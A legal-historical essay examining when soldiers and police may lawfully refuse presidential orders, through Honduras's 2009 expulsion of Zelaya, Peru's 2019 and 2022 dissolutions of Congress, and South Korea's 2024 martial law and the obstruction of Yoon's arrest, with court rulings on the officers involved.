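The warrant covered the search and the arrest but did not authorise anyone to take Zelaya abroad. Article 102 of the constitution forbids expelling any Honduran. The prosecutor had asked the Supreme Court to inform Zelaya of the charges and hear his testimony, so the soldiers should have brought him before a judge. They flew him to Costa Rica instead, which prevented the hearing he had been arrested for. Junior officers would have had trouble checking any of this, because the Court kept the case secret until 30 June. The Inter-American Commission recorded claims that no warrant had existed at the time of the arrest.

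Colonel Herberth Bayardo Inestroza, the army's top lawyer, admitted within days that the expulsion was unlawful. "We know there was a crime there," he told the Miami Herald, in an interview that Diario Judío reprinted as *Top Honduran military lawyer*. He said the senior commanders had made the decision. If they had jailed Zelaya, he argued, a mob would have tried to free him and soldiers would have had to shoot. He expected a court to acquit the commanders under Article 24 of the penal code, which he said allowed for hard decisions made for the good of the state. The armed forces' legal office also argued necessity in a written reply to a criminal complaint on 30 July.

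The argument fails Lord Mansfield's test because the commanders had other remedies. The soldiers had Zelaya on an air base, where a judge could have questioned him, and they could have flown him to another base in Honduras. The expulsion did not prevent shooting either. On 5 July thousands gathered at the airport in Tegucigalpa, the capital, because Zelaya was trying to fly home. Troops fired on the crowd, and a young man named Isis Obed Murillo died from a bullet to the head.

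Inestroza also said that soldiers trained to fight leftist guerrillas could not work with a leftist government. Vásquez's refusal to deliver the boxes was still legally sound, but Inestroza's remark makes it harder to believe that respect for the courts was the commanders' only motive.

### Who could remove a president

Later on 28 June, Congress heard a letter of resignation that Zelaya immediately denied writing. It then passed a decree removing him and making its own president, Roberto Micheletti, president of the republic. The vice-president had resigned months earlier, so Micheletti was next in line under Article 242. But Congress had repealed the constitution's impeachment clause in 2003, and no remaining article expressly gave it the power to remove a president.

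| Body | Provisions it relied on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Honduran Congress, June 2009 | Chiefly Article 205(20), on approving or disapproving the executive's conduct, and Article 242, on succession | Zelaya had lost office and Micheletti replaced him |
| Honduran Supreme Court, June 2009 | Articles 304, 306 and 313, on trying high officials and using public forces to enforce rulings | The arrest was lawful, and after the decree Zelaya was no longer a high official |
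| Organization of American States (OAS), July 2009 | Articles 20 and 21 of its Democratic Charter | The removal was unconstitutional, and Honduras lost its right to take part in the OAS |
| Law Library of Congress, August 2009 | Article 205(20), read with Congress's power to interpret the constitution under Article 205(10), and Article 102 | Congress and the courts had applied Honduran law, but the expulsion was illegal |
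| Truth and Reconciliation Commission, July 2011 | The lack of any constitutional power for Congress to remove a president | The removal was a coup, and Zelaya had also broken the law |

The Law Library reasoned that Congress had implicitly interpreted its power to "disapprove" of a president's conduct as a power to remove him. That is hard to accept because Article 205(10) requires two-thirds of all deputies to vote for an interpretation, and the decree did not cite that article. There is also a problem with the repealed clause, which had only let Congress declare grounds for a case against the president. On the Law Library's reading, Congress had given up that power but kept the much larger one of removing him by itself.

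Thirteen Honduran deputies complained to the US Congress of errors and bias in the study, according to CounterVortex's *Honduras*. JURIST's *Law Library of Congress refusing to retract report on Honduras coup* (2009) reports that senior Democrats demanded a retraction and the library refused. Opinio Juris' *The (Arguably) Legal Coup in Honduras* (2009), a post on an international law blog, made the more damaging point that the study had concluded that the Honduran authorities judged their own actions to be lawful, which nobody had disputed.

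Other defenders of the removal relied on Article 239, although the decree removing Zelaya did not cite it. *When a coup isn’t*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that Zelaya had ceased to be president automatically by trying to change the rules on succession, but conceded that his exile was most likely illegal. The American law professor Cassel (2009), in *Honduras*, asked exactly when that had happened and who was supposed to decide. If the article took effect automatically, Zelaya might have lost office months earlier without anyone noticing. Russia's Article 121-6 had the same defect in 1993.

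Cassel concluded that the removal was a coup, because the only constitutional remedy was a criminal trial before the Supreme Court. He had to revise his article after a reader told him that the impeachment clause no longer existed. An officer with a few hours to decide could easily have made the same mistake.

Foreign governments mostly agreed with Cassel's conclusion. The OAS suspended Honduras by 33 votes to none. In a secret cable of 24 July, reproduced in Latin America Bureau's *WikiLeaks involve Honduras*, the US embassy called the removal an illegal coup. The embassy accepted that Zelaya might have broken the law and that the constitution might lack clear procedures for dealing with a president who did.

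The next elected president, Porfirio Lobo, set up the Truth and Reconciliation Commission under Eduardo Stein, a former vice-president of Guatemala. LatinNews' *It was a coup, but now what?* (2011) reports that the commission found that Congress had no authority to remove Zelaya and that Micheletti's government was illegal. According to Stabroek News' *Honduran truth commission slams both sides in ‘09 coup* (2011), the commission also found that police and soldiers had killed 20 people.

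The commission used a definition of a coup from the Human Rights Foundation, an American organisation, that requires, among other things, a clear violation of the constitutional procedure for removing a president. Yet JURIST's *Honduras truth commission says coup against Zelaya was unconstitutional* (2011) reports that the commission found no formal procedure for removing an elected official. The two findings are compatible if, as Cassel argued, Congress had to wait for the Supreme Court to try Zelaya. The commission also blamed Zelaya for ignoring the Court's orders. None of these bodies gave a reason to condemn an officer who refused both to deliver the boxes and to fly Zelaya abroad.

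### The officers since 2009

The president of the Supreme Court, Jorge Rivera, cleared Vásquez and five other commanders of abuse of authority in January 2010. He found that they had not meant to harm Zelaya and had needed to remove him to keep the peace, according to JURIST's *Honduras court finds military officials not guilty for Zelaya removal* (2010). Twelve of the fifteen justices later upheld his decision, Friendship Americas reports. The outcome matched Inestroza's prediction, and it came from the same court whose warrant the commanders had exceeded. Lobo also granted Zelaya and the military leaders an amnesty that January.

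Prosecutors returned to the events of 2009 during the presidency of Zelaya's wife, Xiomara Castro. In January 2025 police arrested Vásquez and two other retired generals, Venancio Cervantes and Carlos Roberto Puerto, over Murillo's death and the attempted murder of another demonstrator. The charges did not concern the expulsion, and no court order from June 2009 could have justified firing on the crowd. A court moved the three men to house arrest, but in March an appeal court ordered them back to prison. Cervantes and Puerto surrendered and Vásquez went into hiding. By the end of the year the reward for information leading to his capture had reached 35 million lempiras, or about $1.3 million.

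The general election of November 2025 revived part of the 2009 dispute over the army's role in voting. The armed forces chief, Roosevelt Hernández, asked the electoral council for copies of the presidential tally sheets, and critics objected that soldiers may guard and carry votes but not check the count. The parties disputed the result for weeks, but Hernández is not known to have received a presidential order that a court had forbidden him to carry out.

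The winner, Nasry Asfura, came from the party opposed to Castro's. Two weeks after he took office, the police removed Vásquez from their most-wanted list, according to Swissinfo's *Exmilitar hondureño afirma que «la verdad prevalece»*. On 11 November 2026 the Supreme Court suspended Vásquez's arrest warrant. Nine justices voted for him. Infobae's *Honduras suspende orden de captura contra exjefe castrense* (2026) reports five votes against, while La Prensa's *Corte ordena que Romeo Vásquez Velásquez pueda defenderse en libertad* (2026) reports six.

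Vásquez had called the prosecution Zelaya's revenge. After the ruling he thanked the nine justices, the president of Congress and the president of the republic, according to Quintero (2026), in *Romeo Vásquez Velásquez agradece respaldo social y reacciona a resolución*. The murder case and a separate money laundering case against him continue. Cervantes and Puerto were still in prison when the Court ruled.

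## Peru 2019 and 2022: two attempts to dissolve Congress

On 30 September 2019 President Martín Vizcarra dissolved Peru's Congress, and the heads of the armed forces and police supported him. On 7 December 2022 President Pedro Castillo announced that he was dissolving Congress, but the commanders refused to support him, and police arrested him within about two hours. Peru's commanders had no court ruling on either day, unlike General Vásquez in Honduras, who had court orders to rely on when he refused to deliver the ballot boxes.

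Both presidents governed under the 1993 constitution. It makes the president supreme commander of the armed forces and police, but it subordinates those forces to constitutional authority and forbids them to "deliberate", which means to take part in politics. The commanders therefore had the same legal duties in 2022 as in 2019.

### Article 134

Peru's prime minister can ask Congress for a vote of confidence on behalf of the cabinet, and if Congress refuses, the whole cabinet falls. Under Article 134 of the constitution, the president may dissolve Congress once it has censured or refused confidence to two cabinets. The decree must call elections within four months under the existing electoral system. The president cannot dissolve Congress in the last year of its term or during a state of siege. A smaller body of deputies, the Permanent Commission, stays in office while Congress is dissolved.

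An officer could check most of these conditions with a calendar and a record of votes, but the 2019 dispute was about what counted as a refusal.

### Confidence refused "in fact"

Congress had refused confidence to one cabinet in September 2017, under Vizcarra's predecessor, so Vizcarra needed one more refusal before he could dissolve Congress. In the autumn of 2019 Congress was about to replace six of the seven judges of the Constitutional Tribunal. The national ombudsman asked it to postpone electing them, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had raised concerns about the selection process.

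The Tribunal Constitucional's *Caso sobre la disolución del Congreso de la República* (2020) records the events of 30 September. At 11.45 the prime minister, Salvador del Solar, asked Congress for confidence on two points: a bill to make the selection of judges more open, and a halt to the selection already under way. He told the deputies that continuing the selection would amount to refusing confidence. The president of Congress, Pedro Olaechea, said that they would debate the request after electing the judges, or at the next session. Deputies voted 80 to 34 against a motion to debate it first, and at 13.35 they elected a judge with 88 votes. In the afternoon they granted confidence by 50 votes to 31, with 13 abstentions. At 17.41 Vizcarra announced on television that Congress had refused confidence "in fact" and that he was dissolving it.

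The deputies stayed in the building, suspended Vizcarra for "temporary incapacity" and swore in the second vice-president, Mercedes Aráoz, as acting president. The commanders now owed obedience to Aráoz unless the dissolution was valid, in which case the people who had suspended Vizcarra were no longer deputies. That evening the commanders went to the presidential palace, and Vizcarra's office published a photograph of them sitting with him. Aráoz resigned on 1 October, about a day after taking the oath.

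Vizcarra's dissolution may also have been invalid because no minister had countersigned it when he announced it. Article 120 makes a president's acts void without a minister's countersignature, and by his own account Congress had just brought down his cabinet. A new prime minister signed the decree later that day. The Tribunal eventually held that this signature made the dissolution valid from the moment of the broadcast, since Congress might otherwise suspend a president while he was still forming a cabinet. That reading is sensible, but it was not available to officers on the evening of 30 September.

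### The ruling of January 2020

Olaechea sued on behalf of the Permanent Commission, and on 14 January 2020 the Tribunal upheld the dissolution by four votes to three. The majority accepted that Congress normally refuses confidence by an express vote. But del Solar had made two requests, and the favourable vote in the afternoon could grant only the first, because Congress had already refused the second by electing a judge.

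The three dissenters, Augusto Ferrero, Ernesto Blume and José Luis Sardón, would have ruled for Congress. They held that only an express vote can refuse confidence, and that a cabinet may not use the procedure to interfere with Congress's exclusive power to elect the Tribunal's judges. Óscar Urviola Hani, a former president of the Tribunal, similarly argued in the press that an act of Congress exists only if Congress observes the required formalities, so a president cannot infer one from its conduct. The columnist Federico Salazar (2020) compared the president under this ruling to a water diviner, able to detect the will of a body that has not formally expressed it.

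The majority had the better account of what happened that day, because deputies could not vote at five o'clock to suspend an election they had already held at half past one. Its rule is harder to defend, because a president who may treat a favourable vote as a refusal decides for himself whether he has met the main condition for dissolving Congress. The majority replied that the Tribunal could always review his decision, but this review took three and a half months, and by then the election of a new Congress was twelve days away. Urviola Hani had already concluded that Congress could not win, since nobody was going to reverse a dissolution that most Peruvians supported.

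The majority also held that a cabinet may not use a confidence vote to dictate a decision that belongs to another body. When asked whether this contradicted the result, the Tribunal Constitucional answered that asking Congress to postpone choosing judges is different from making the choice for it. Six of the seven judges had an interest in that distinction, because they kept their seats longer when Congress did not finish replacing them. Two of those six still voted against the dissolution.

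In May 2024 a later Congress took forward complaints that del Solar had asked for confidence without his cabinet's approval. According to a court document published by LP Derecho (2025), he replied that the cabinet had approved the request and that the charge contradicted the Tribunal's ruling.

### Castillo's broadcast

On the afternoon of 7 December 2022, Congress was due to vote on a third motion to remove Castillo for "permanent moral incapacity". He went on television shortly before noon. According to a Supreme Court order issued the next day (Corte Suprema, 2022), he dissolved Congress, set up an emergency government, promised elections to a new Congress with power to write a constitution, imposed a curfew and placed the justice system under "reorganisation". He also gave people with illegal weapons 72 hours to hand them to the police, according to the official text (Congreso de la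 República, 2022).

Article 134 requires Congress to have refused confidence to two cabinets, and even on Castillo's own count it had refused it to only one. In November his government had claimed that Congress refused confidence on two motions, an argument that drew partly on Vizcarra's, but the same cabinet had put forward both. Castillo also called for a Congress with power to replace the constitution, while the article requires elections for an ordinary one. No dissolution decree with a minister's signature ever appeared.

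Within about an hour, the ministers of economy, foreign affairs, justice and labour resigned. The president of the Constitutional Tribunal called the broadcast a coup, and the vice-president, Dina Boluarte, rejected it. The armed forces and police then issued a joint statement setting out the Article 134 condition and declaring that they would not comply with any act contrary to the constitutional order. This also let every unit know what the others would do. A statement by Peru's Catholic bishops (Conferencia Episcopal Peruana, 2022) quoted Article 46 of the constitution, under which nobody owes obedience to a usurping government.

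According to the Supreme Court, Congress voted to remove Castillo at about one o'clock, by 101 votes to 6 with 10 abstentions. Removal required 87 votes. Castillo left the palace for the Mexican embassy to ask for asylum, according to Panamericana's *Sucedió en el 2025* (2025), but the police officers escorting him arrested him on the way. Boluarte took the oath as president that afternoon.

### What an officer could know within an hour

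| | 30 September 2019 | 7 December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of confidence | One by vote in 2017, and one that Vizcarra inferred | None by vote, and one cabinet on the government's own claim |
| Elections promised | An ordinary Congress, within four months | A Congress with power to write a new constitution |
| Ministers | A new prime minister signed the decree | Several resigned |
| Constitutional Tribunal | Silent until January | Its president called the broadcast a coup |
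| Rival president | Aráoz, for about a day | None until Congress voted |

In 2022 an officer could judge whether the president had the power to dissolve Congress by counting whether it had refused confidence to two cabinets. The same test would have misled him in 2019. Congress had granted confidence by 50 votes to 31, so he would have concluded that Vizcarra had no power to dissolve it and sided with Aráoz, but the Tribunal upheld the dissolution the following January. A more careful officer would have seen that the law was unsettled and kept obeying Vizcarra until a court ruled otherwise. The presumption that official acts are valid supports that course.

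The commanders' behaviour on both days fits a simple legal rule, which is to obey the sitting president unless his order plainly breaks the constitution. It fits a less respectable rule equally well, which is to side with the likely winner. Vizcarra was popular in 2019 and Congress was not, so the commanders who stood by him were also joining the side likely to win. Castillo had low ratings, and his ministers were leaving while the commanders made up their minds. Congress was even less popular than he was, but his supporters could do nothing for him in Lima between noon and one o'clock. They protested for weeks afterwards, especially in the south, where soldiers fired on them in Ayacucho.

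The two cases therefore cannot separate the effect of the text from the effect of the leader's support, because the president with the stronger legal argument also had more public support. A popular president who dissolved Congress after only one refusal would be a better test, but Peru has not had one under its 1993 constitution. (Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the army's help in 1992, under an earlier one.) The joint statement does show that the commanders wanted a legal reason they could state publicly. Article 134 gave them one in 2022, whereas in 2019 they would have had to explain why a vote in favour counted as a vote against.

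### Whether Congress broke its own rules

Castillo's defenders argue that his removal was unlawful too. In June 2026 the United Nations Working Group on Arbitrary Detention called his detention arbitrary and recommended his release. According to Infobae's *Se frustra sesión de la Corte Suprema* (2026), the group found that Congress had brought the session forward without the 26 signatures its rules require and without notifying him. The group also found that Congress had not first authorised his prosecution in the way the constitution requires for high officials. His lawyers have also pointed out that an immediate removal vote needs the agreement of four-fifths of the deputies, or 104, and only 101 voted to remove him.

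A Lima court rejected a petition based on the group's opinion, holding that such opinions do not bind Peru. That holding leaves the opinion's criticism unresolved. Deputies can reply that a president who had just ordered their dissolution and a curfew was unlikely to let them meet three days later. This argument from necessity is stronger than the one the Honduran commanders had for flying Zelaya abroad, since deputies who waited might have lost the chance to act at all. But they could still have notified Castillo by telephone and voted the same afternoon.

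The defect in the vote made no difference to most officials. Even if the vote was void and Castillo was still president, he had no power to dissolve Congress, so a soldier would still have had to refuse the order. The officers in his escort were in a weaker legal position. They were supposed to protect the president, and if he still held office, they needed another legal basis for arresting him. Vigilante.pe's *Vacancia presidencial Pedro Castillo* (2022) lists the four grounds on which a sitting president can face charges under Article 117, including dissolving Congress outside Article 134, but that procedure starts with an accusation in Congress. Boluarte's claim to the presidency also depended on the vote, though no minister, commander or court is known to have continued obeying Castillo.

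### The trial and the appeal

Prosecutors charged Castillo with rebellion and asked for 34 years in prison. On 27 November 2025 a special chamber of the Supreme Court convicted him of the lesser offence of conspiracy to rebel and sentenced him to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days. It acquitted him of abuse of authority and serious disturbance of the peace. Under Peruvian law rebellion means taking up arms, and no unit had acted on his behalf, so the officials' refusal probably helped reduce his sentence.

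Castillo's last prime minister, Betssy Chávez, and his interior minister, Willy Huerta, received the same term. Aníbal Torres, by then an adviser, received 6 years and 8 months because of his age. According to El Comercio's *TC rechaza pedido de Pedro Castillo*, the judges found the defendants had agreed to attack the constitutional order and taken on roles in carrying out the broadcast.

The chamber acquitted three police officers. One of them, General Manuel Lozada, commanded the police in Lima, and callers had repeatedly phoned him that day to tell him to let Castillo's supporters through. In their appeal, quoted in El Comercio's *Pedro Castillo*, the prosecutors concede that he did not agree to this but complain that he did not refuse immediately. They want him to serve a sentence as long as Castillo's. That would be a severe penalty for hesitating, especially since some of the calls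 came before the broadcast, when nobody had yet announced a dissolution. The prosecutors also say that he did not stay in touch with his own superiors, which is a fairer criticism, since their statement would have settled the matter for him.

The conviction may be overturned. Prosecutors had investigated both rebellion and conspiracy but took only rebellion to trial, and the judges brought conspiracy back as an alternative charge in September 2025, two months before the verdict. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court's permanent criminal chamber admitted the appeals. Infobae's *PJ exige a Fiscalía Suprema explicar por qué no acusó* (2026) reports that the chamber also ordered prosecutors to explain when and why they had dropped the conspiracy charge. In La República's *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena al expresidente Castillo* (2026), unnamed court sources said they expected the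 chamber to annul the trial and, at best, order a new one. Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026) reported in late November that the chamber had not set a hearing date.

Annulment alone would not free Castillo. He is also in pre-trial detention until 8 March 2027 in a separate corruption case, according to Infobae's *Corte Suprema admite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra su condena* (2026). Mexico has granted Chávez asylum, and Huerta and Torres remain free until the court decides the appeal.

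## South Korea 2024–2025: martial law and the arrest warrant

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and ordered soldiers and police to the National Assembly, the country's parliament. Unlike Peru's commanders, who publicly refused to support Pedro Castillo in 2022, Yoon's commanders sent their troops, but some of the officers below them stalled or asked questions. The Assembly voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon announced it. A month later investigators came to Yoon's residence with a court warrant for his arrest, and his bodyguards kept them out.

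### Article 77

Article 77 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987; Korea Legislation Research Institute English text) lets the president proclaim martial law in war or a similar national emergency, when he needs troops for a military purpose or to keep public order. He may then restrict the need for warrants, the freedoms of speech, press, assembly and association, and the powers of the executive and the judiciary, but the article does not list the powers of the legislature. He must notify the National Assembly without delay, and if a majority of all its members (151 of 300) asks him to lift martial law, he "shall comply".

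Yoon said that the opposition, which controlled the Assembly, had paralysed his government by impeaching officials and cutting the budget. He also cited suspicions of election fraud. The Constitutional Court later found some merit in the first complaint. Its ruling, as translated in the blog post *Full English Translation of the Constitutional Court’s Ruling on the Impeachment*, said that the Assembly had introduced 22 impeachment motions during his presidency, which raised concerns that it was using them as a political weapon. But only two impeachment trials were in progress on 3 December, and the full Assembly had not yet voted on the budget. Yoon also argued that he had meant martial law only as a warning to the public. Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the Court denied that any such form of martial law exists.

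Few police officers would have felt able to judge whether the country faced an emergency, which is normally the president's decision. They could much more easily see that martial law did not allow them to close the Assembly, because Article 77 gives the president no power over the legislature and keeping its members out would prevent the only vote that could overrule him.

The article leaves one gap, because a vote obliges the president to lift martial law but does not end it automatically. Article 89 also requires the State Council, South Korea's cabinet, to deliberate on ending it. Yoon therefore still had to take the last formal step.

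### The night of 3 December

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22.27 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 22.50 | Police close the Assembly's gates |
| 23.00 | A martial law proclamation bans the Assembly's activities |
| 23.07 | Police start letting members and staff through |
| 23.37 | Police close the gates completely |
| 23.50 | The first special forces helicopters land in the grounds |
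| 00.35 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 01.00 | The Assembly votes to lift martial law |
| 04.30 | The cabinet approves the end of martial law |

The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, and the Seoul police chief, Kim Bong-sik, had learned earlier that evening that troops were coming. Yoon called Cho six times, according to the Constitutional Court, and Cho ordered the Assembly's gates closed completely. Some members climbed over the fence, and others never got in. Mok Hyun-tae, who headed the Assembly's own police guard, also restricted entry but quietly let some members and officials through. That detail comes from the judgment in Yoon's insurrection trial, summarized in The Asia Business Daily's *Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason*.

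The most disputed testimony concerns a telephone call to Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who led the Army Special Warfare Command. Kwak testified that at about half past midnight Yoon told him that the Assembly did not seem to have a quorum yet, and to break down the door and drag out the people inside. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, testified that the word used was "agents" (*yowon*), meaning the soldiers, not "lawmakers" (*uiwon*). The Constitutional Court accepted Kwak's account. If Yoon mentioned a quorum, he must have meant lawmakers, because soldiers do not count towards one.

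Accounts differ on what Kwak did next. He said he considered the order unlawful and did not carry it out, but one of his brigade commanders, Lee Sang-hyun, testified that Kwak had passed it on as the president's order. Assembly staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers, who never reached the chamber.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified at Yoon's impeachment trial that his commander, Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, told him to go in and bring the lawmakers out. Cho said he asked Lee to reconsider and told troops still on their way not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly. Yoon's lawyers challenged his credibility. The court in the insurrection case was also more cautious about Lee, finding that he intended his troops to guard the area around the main building.

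The Defense Counterintelligence Command was supposed to make arrests. Kim Yong-hyun read its commander, Yeo In-hyung, a list of 14 people, and the officers Yeo sent understood that they should start with the Speaker and the leaders of the two main parties. Yeo asked Hong Jang-won, the first deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, to help locate people on the list. Hong testified that he did not help, and that Yoon had told him by telephone to round them all up. Yoon maintained that the call was about catching spies.

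Yeo's command also sent teams to take servers from the National Election Commission. The officer leading them told the Assembly that the command's lawyers had objected, so he had the teams wait at a distance. Soldiers from another unit had meanwhile entered the Commission's headquarters, taken the duty officers' phones and filmed its computer systems.

### Three and a half hours after the vote

All 190 members present voted to lift martial law, as The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Approves 'Martial Law Lift Proposal'* reports. Soldiers began leaving the building soon afterwards. The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, declared martial law void, but military officials said it would continue until the president lifted it. Yoon did not announce that he would comply until about 4.27 a.m.

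For those three and a half hours, an officer could reasonably think that martial law was still formally in force, but not that Yoon was entitled to maintain it. An order to hold a road or a depot until the cabinet met might have been defensible, but any new move against the Assembly would have defied the vote.

It is uncertain whether Yoon considered such a move. The trial court found that No Sang-won, a retired intelligence commander who had helped Kim Yong-hyun prepare, discussed countermeasures with him after the vote. *On the day martial law was declared* (Kang and Kim, 2026) includes radio messages from the troops' helicopters on 4 December, among them "We're going to the National Assembly one more time" and a question about fuel. The messages suggest that somebody was considering another deployment, but they do not establish who it was or whether Yoon had ordered it.

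The Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to the resistance of citizens and the restraint of soldiers and police. But some of that restraint came from their superiors. The trial court found that Yoon had told the troops not to carry live ammunition, and that Kim Yong-hyun had briefed commanders only in hints, which left them both hoping and fearing that the plan might not go ahead. A soldier facing unarmed clerks and television cameras also had reasons to hold back that were unrelated to Article 77. Colonel Cho's instruction about the bridge is better evidence that an officer's own judgement made a difference, if his testimony is accurate.

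### The warrant and the objections to it

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. Under Article 65 an impeached president may not use his powers until the Constitutional Court rules. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president, but the Assembly impeached him as well on 27 December, and the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, took over. The Presidential Security Service still had to protect Yoon, who was living in the official residence, but he could no longer lawfully command it.

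Yoon ignored three summonses from the Corruption Investigation Office for High-ranking Officials (CIO). On 31 December a judge at the Seoul Western District Court issued one warrant to detain him and another to search his residence for him.

Yoon's lawyers first objected that the CIO had no jurisdiction. The CIO's statute lets it investigate abuse of authority but not insurrection, though it may also investigate directly related crimes that it discovers during an investigation. Article 84 of the constitution protects a sitting president from criminal charges except for insurrection or treason. The lawyers argued that the CIO had opened an abuse-of-authority case, which could not go to trial while Yoon was president, in order to investigate insurrection. The CIO replied that Article 84 prevents charges but not an investigation, and that the alleged abuse of authority and the alleged insurrection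 consisted of the same acts.

The objection was serious. The court that tried Yoon for insurrection in 2026 accepted the CIO's jurisdiction but conceded that a narrower reading matched the statute's literal wording. It also said that the accusation of using a pretext was "not entirely without basis". The judges thought the point had little effect on the trial, because the police and prosecutors had gathered enough evidence of their own. According to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*, an appeal court also upheld the warrants and rejected a complaint that the CIO should have applied to a different district court.

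A second objection concerned places that hold military secrets. Under Articles 110 and 111 of the Criminal Procedure Act, investigators need consent to search such places or to seize official secrets, although the person in charge may refuse only if the search would gravely harm the national interest. The judge had written on the search warrant that these articles did not apply. Yoon's lawyers argued that a judge cannot suspend a statute, which is true as a general rule. The investigators replied that the articles protect documents and other objects, but they were looking for a person. The Western District Court rejected Yoon's challenge on 5 January, largely for that reason.

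The Service also argued that its duty to protect the president included keeping people out of the residence. In July 2026, the court that convicted its leaders rejected this argument. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘윤석열 체포 방해’ 경호처 간부들 1심 실형*, the judges reasoned that protection means removing threats to a person's body, and that a lawful arrest is not such a threat. They also saw no serious risk to the national interest, so the Service would have had no grounds to refuse entry even if the rules on secret sites had applied.

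A guard at the gate did not have to settle any of this. He could see that a judge had signed the warrant and that no other court had set it aside. The appeal court took the same approach in April 2026. As *Appeals court sentences Yoon to seven years* (2026) summarises the judgment, doubts about the CIO's jurisdiction belonged in legal proceedings, and Yoon could not settle them by force. General Vásquez had faced a similar conflict in Honduras between a court order and a president's order, but Manuel Zelaya was still in office when he gave his order, while Yoon was suspended.

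### 3 January

Investigators and police entered the compound shortly after eight in the morning. The Service had parked buses and other vehicles across the road, and about 200 guards and soldiers stood in rows near the house with their arms linked. The soldiers belonged to army units assigned to protect the residence. After about five and a half hours, the CIO gave up, saying it feared for its people's safety.

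Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the Service's own legal officer had already told its chief, Park Jong-joon, and his deputy, Kim Seong-hoon, several times that they had no legal basis for blocking the warrant. The investigators also showed the guards the original warrant and warned them that obstruction was a crime. Yoon told the Service's leaders that the warrant was illegal and that they had to block it.

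Acting president Choi could have overruled Yoon. The CIO asked him to order the Service to cooperate, but he did not reply. He may have feared that armed guards would ignore him, or that he would be the third leader in a month to lose his powers. His silence helped Yoon, because the guards only had to stay where they were until the warrant expired on 6 January. It also left Yoon, who had no authority over the guards, as the only political leader giving them instructions.

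### Why the second attempt succeeded

The CIO obtained a new warrant on 7 January. Park resigned before anyone used it. The appeal court dated his resignation to 7 January, but it became public only on 10 January, when he went to the police for questioning. His deputy, Kim Seong-hoon, a hardliner, took charge. Kim ignored three police summonses, so a court issued a warrant for his arrest too.

Police and the CIO now addressed the guards individually. They warned that anyone who blocked the warrant could face arrest, dismissal and the loss of a pension, and they offered leniency to those who stood aside. The CIO told the Service and the defence ministry that staff who refused an unlawful order to obstruct the warrant would not be penalised. Several hundred guards each had to make a decision that the Service had previously made as an organisation. Pervez Musharraf's oath had put Pakistan's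 judges in a similar position, but in South Korea a court had authorised the arrest.

On 15 January about 3,000 police officers came to the residence. Some climbed over the parked buses with ladders. Most guards stayed indoors or had taken leave, and they did not form a human wall. Investigators detained Yoon at 10.33. According to *Presidential security deputy chief arrested over alleged obstruction of Yoon arrest warrant* (Lim, 2025), the police had planned to arrest Kim Seong-hoon the same morning but held off at Yoon's request. When they arrested him two days later, Kim said that he had performed his "legitimate security duties" and disputed reports of division within the Service.

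The investigators' promise did not protect the guards from their own managers. In March a court released Yoon, partly because of unresolved doubts about the CIO's powers. Kim then removed from duty a senior officer who had favoured carrying out the warrant, according to *‘尹 영장집행 방해’ 김성훈 전 차장, 경호처 ‘파면’ 처분*. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from the presidency on 4 April, and Lee Jae-myung won the election that followed. The Korea Herald's *Presidential office reprimands 5 senior security officials over botched martial law bid* reports that in June Lee's office suspended five senior security officials and accused the Service's leaders of retaliating against officers who had helped with the arrest. The Service later dismissed Kim.

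### The judgments

The table gives the most recent judgment on each defendant in the insurrection and arrest cases as of early December 2026.

| Defendant | Case | Sentence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol, president | Leading an insurrection | Life | Trial; appeal ruling due 26 January 2027 |
| Yoon Suk Yeol | Obstructing his arrest and bypassing ministers | 7 years | Final |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | Insurrection | 30 years | Trial |
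| No Sang-won, retired commander | Insurrection | 18 years | Trial |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Insurrection | 12 years | Trial |
| Kim Bong-sik, Seoul police chief | Insurrection | 10 years | Trial |
| Mok Hyun-tae, Assembly guard chief | Insurrection | 3 years | Trial |
| Han Duck-soo, prime minister | Insurrection and related offences | 15 years | Partly overturned and sent back in November 2026 |
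| Park Jong-joon, Security Service chief | Obstructing the arrest | 3 years | Final |
| Kim Seong-hoon, Security Service deputy chief | Obstructing the arrest and deleting phone records | 5 years | Further appeal pending |
| Lee Kwang-woo, bodyguard division chief | Obstructing the arrest | 2 years | Final |
| Kim Shin, head of family security | Obstructing the arrest | 1 year, suspended | Final |

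In October 2026 an appeal court also sentenced Park to a year in prison for deleting data from secure phones after the declaration (The Korea Times, *High court overturns acquittal of ex-PSS chief over phone data deletion*, 2026). Yoon, Kim Yong-hyun and Yeo were defendants in a separate case over drones that flew to Pyongyang in October 2024. Prosecutors say Yoon meant the flights as a provocation to justify martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court reduced the sentences to 23 years each for Yoon and Kim and 10 years for Yeo (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). Kwak and Lee Jin-woo were not defendants in Yoon's insurrection trial.

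Yoon's lawyers say the insurrection verdict contains errors of fact and law and followed an "excessive indictment" (Kim, 2026, *Former President Yoon files appeal against insurrection trial verdict*). The trial judges had rejected the prosecution's claim that he planned martial law for a year. They found that he decided only on 1 December to take control of the Assembly, by force if necessary, and they thought the operation was too crude to have been planned for long.

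### What the courts said about following orders

The trial judges held that a defendant who took part in the operation was guilty of insurrection only if he was aware that its purpose was to disable the Assembly, although he could become aware of this during the night. They convicted Mok because he continued to keep members out after Assembly officials had protested and he had seen troops arrive. They accepted that an officer of his rank would have found it hard to assess the orders quickly, and sentenced him to three years in prison. They acquitted Yoon Seung-young, a senior police investigator who had supported the arrest teams, because he might have believed that the teams were following the martial law manual.

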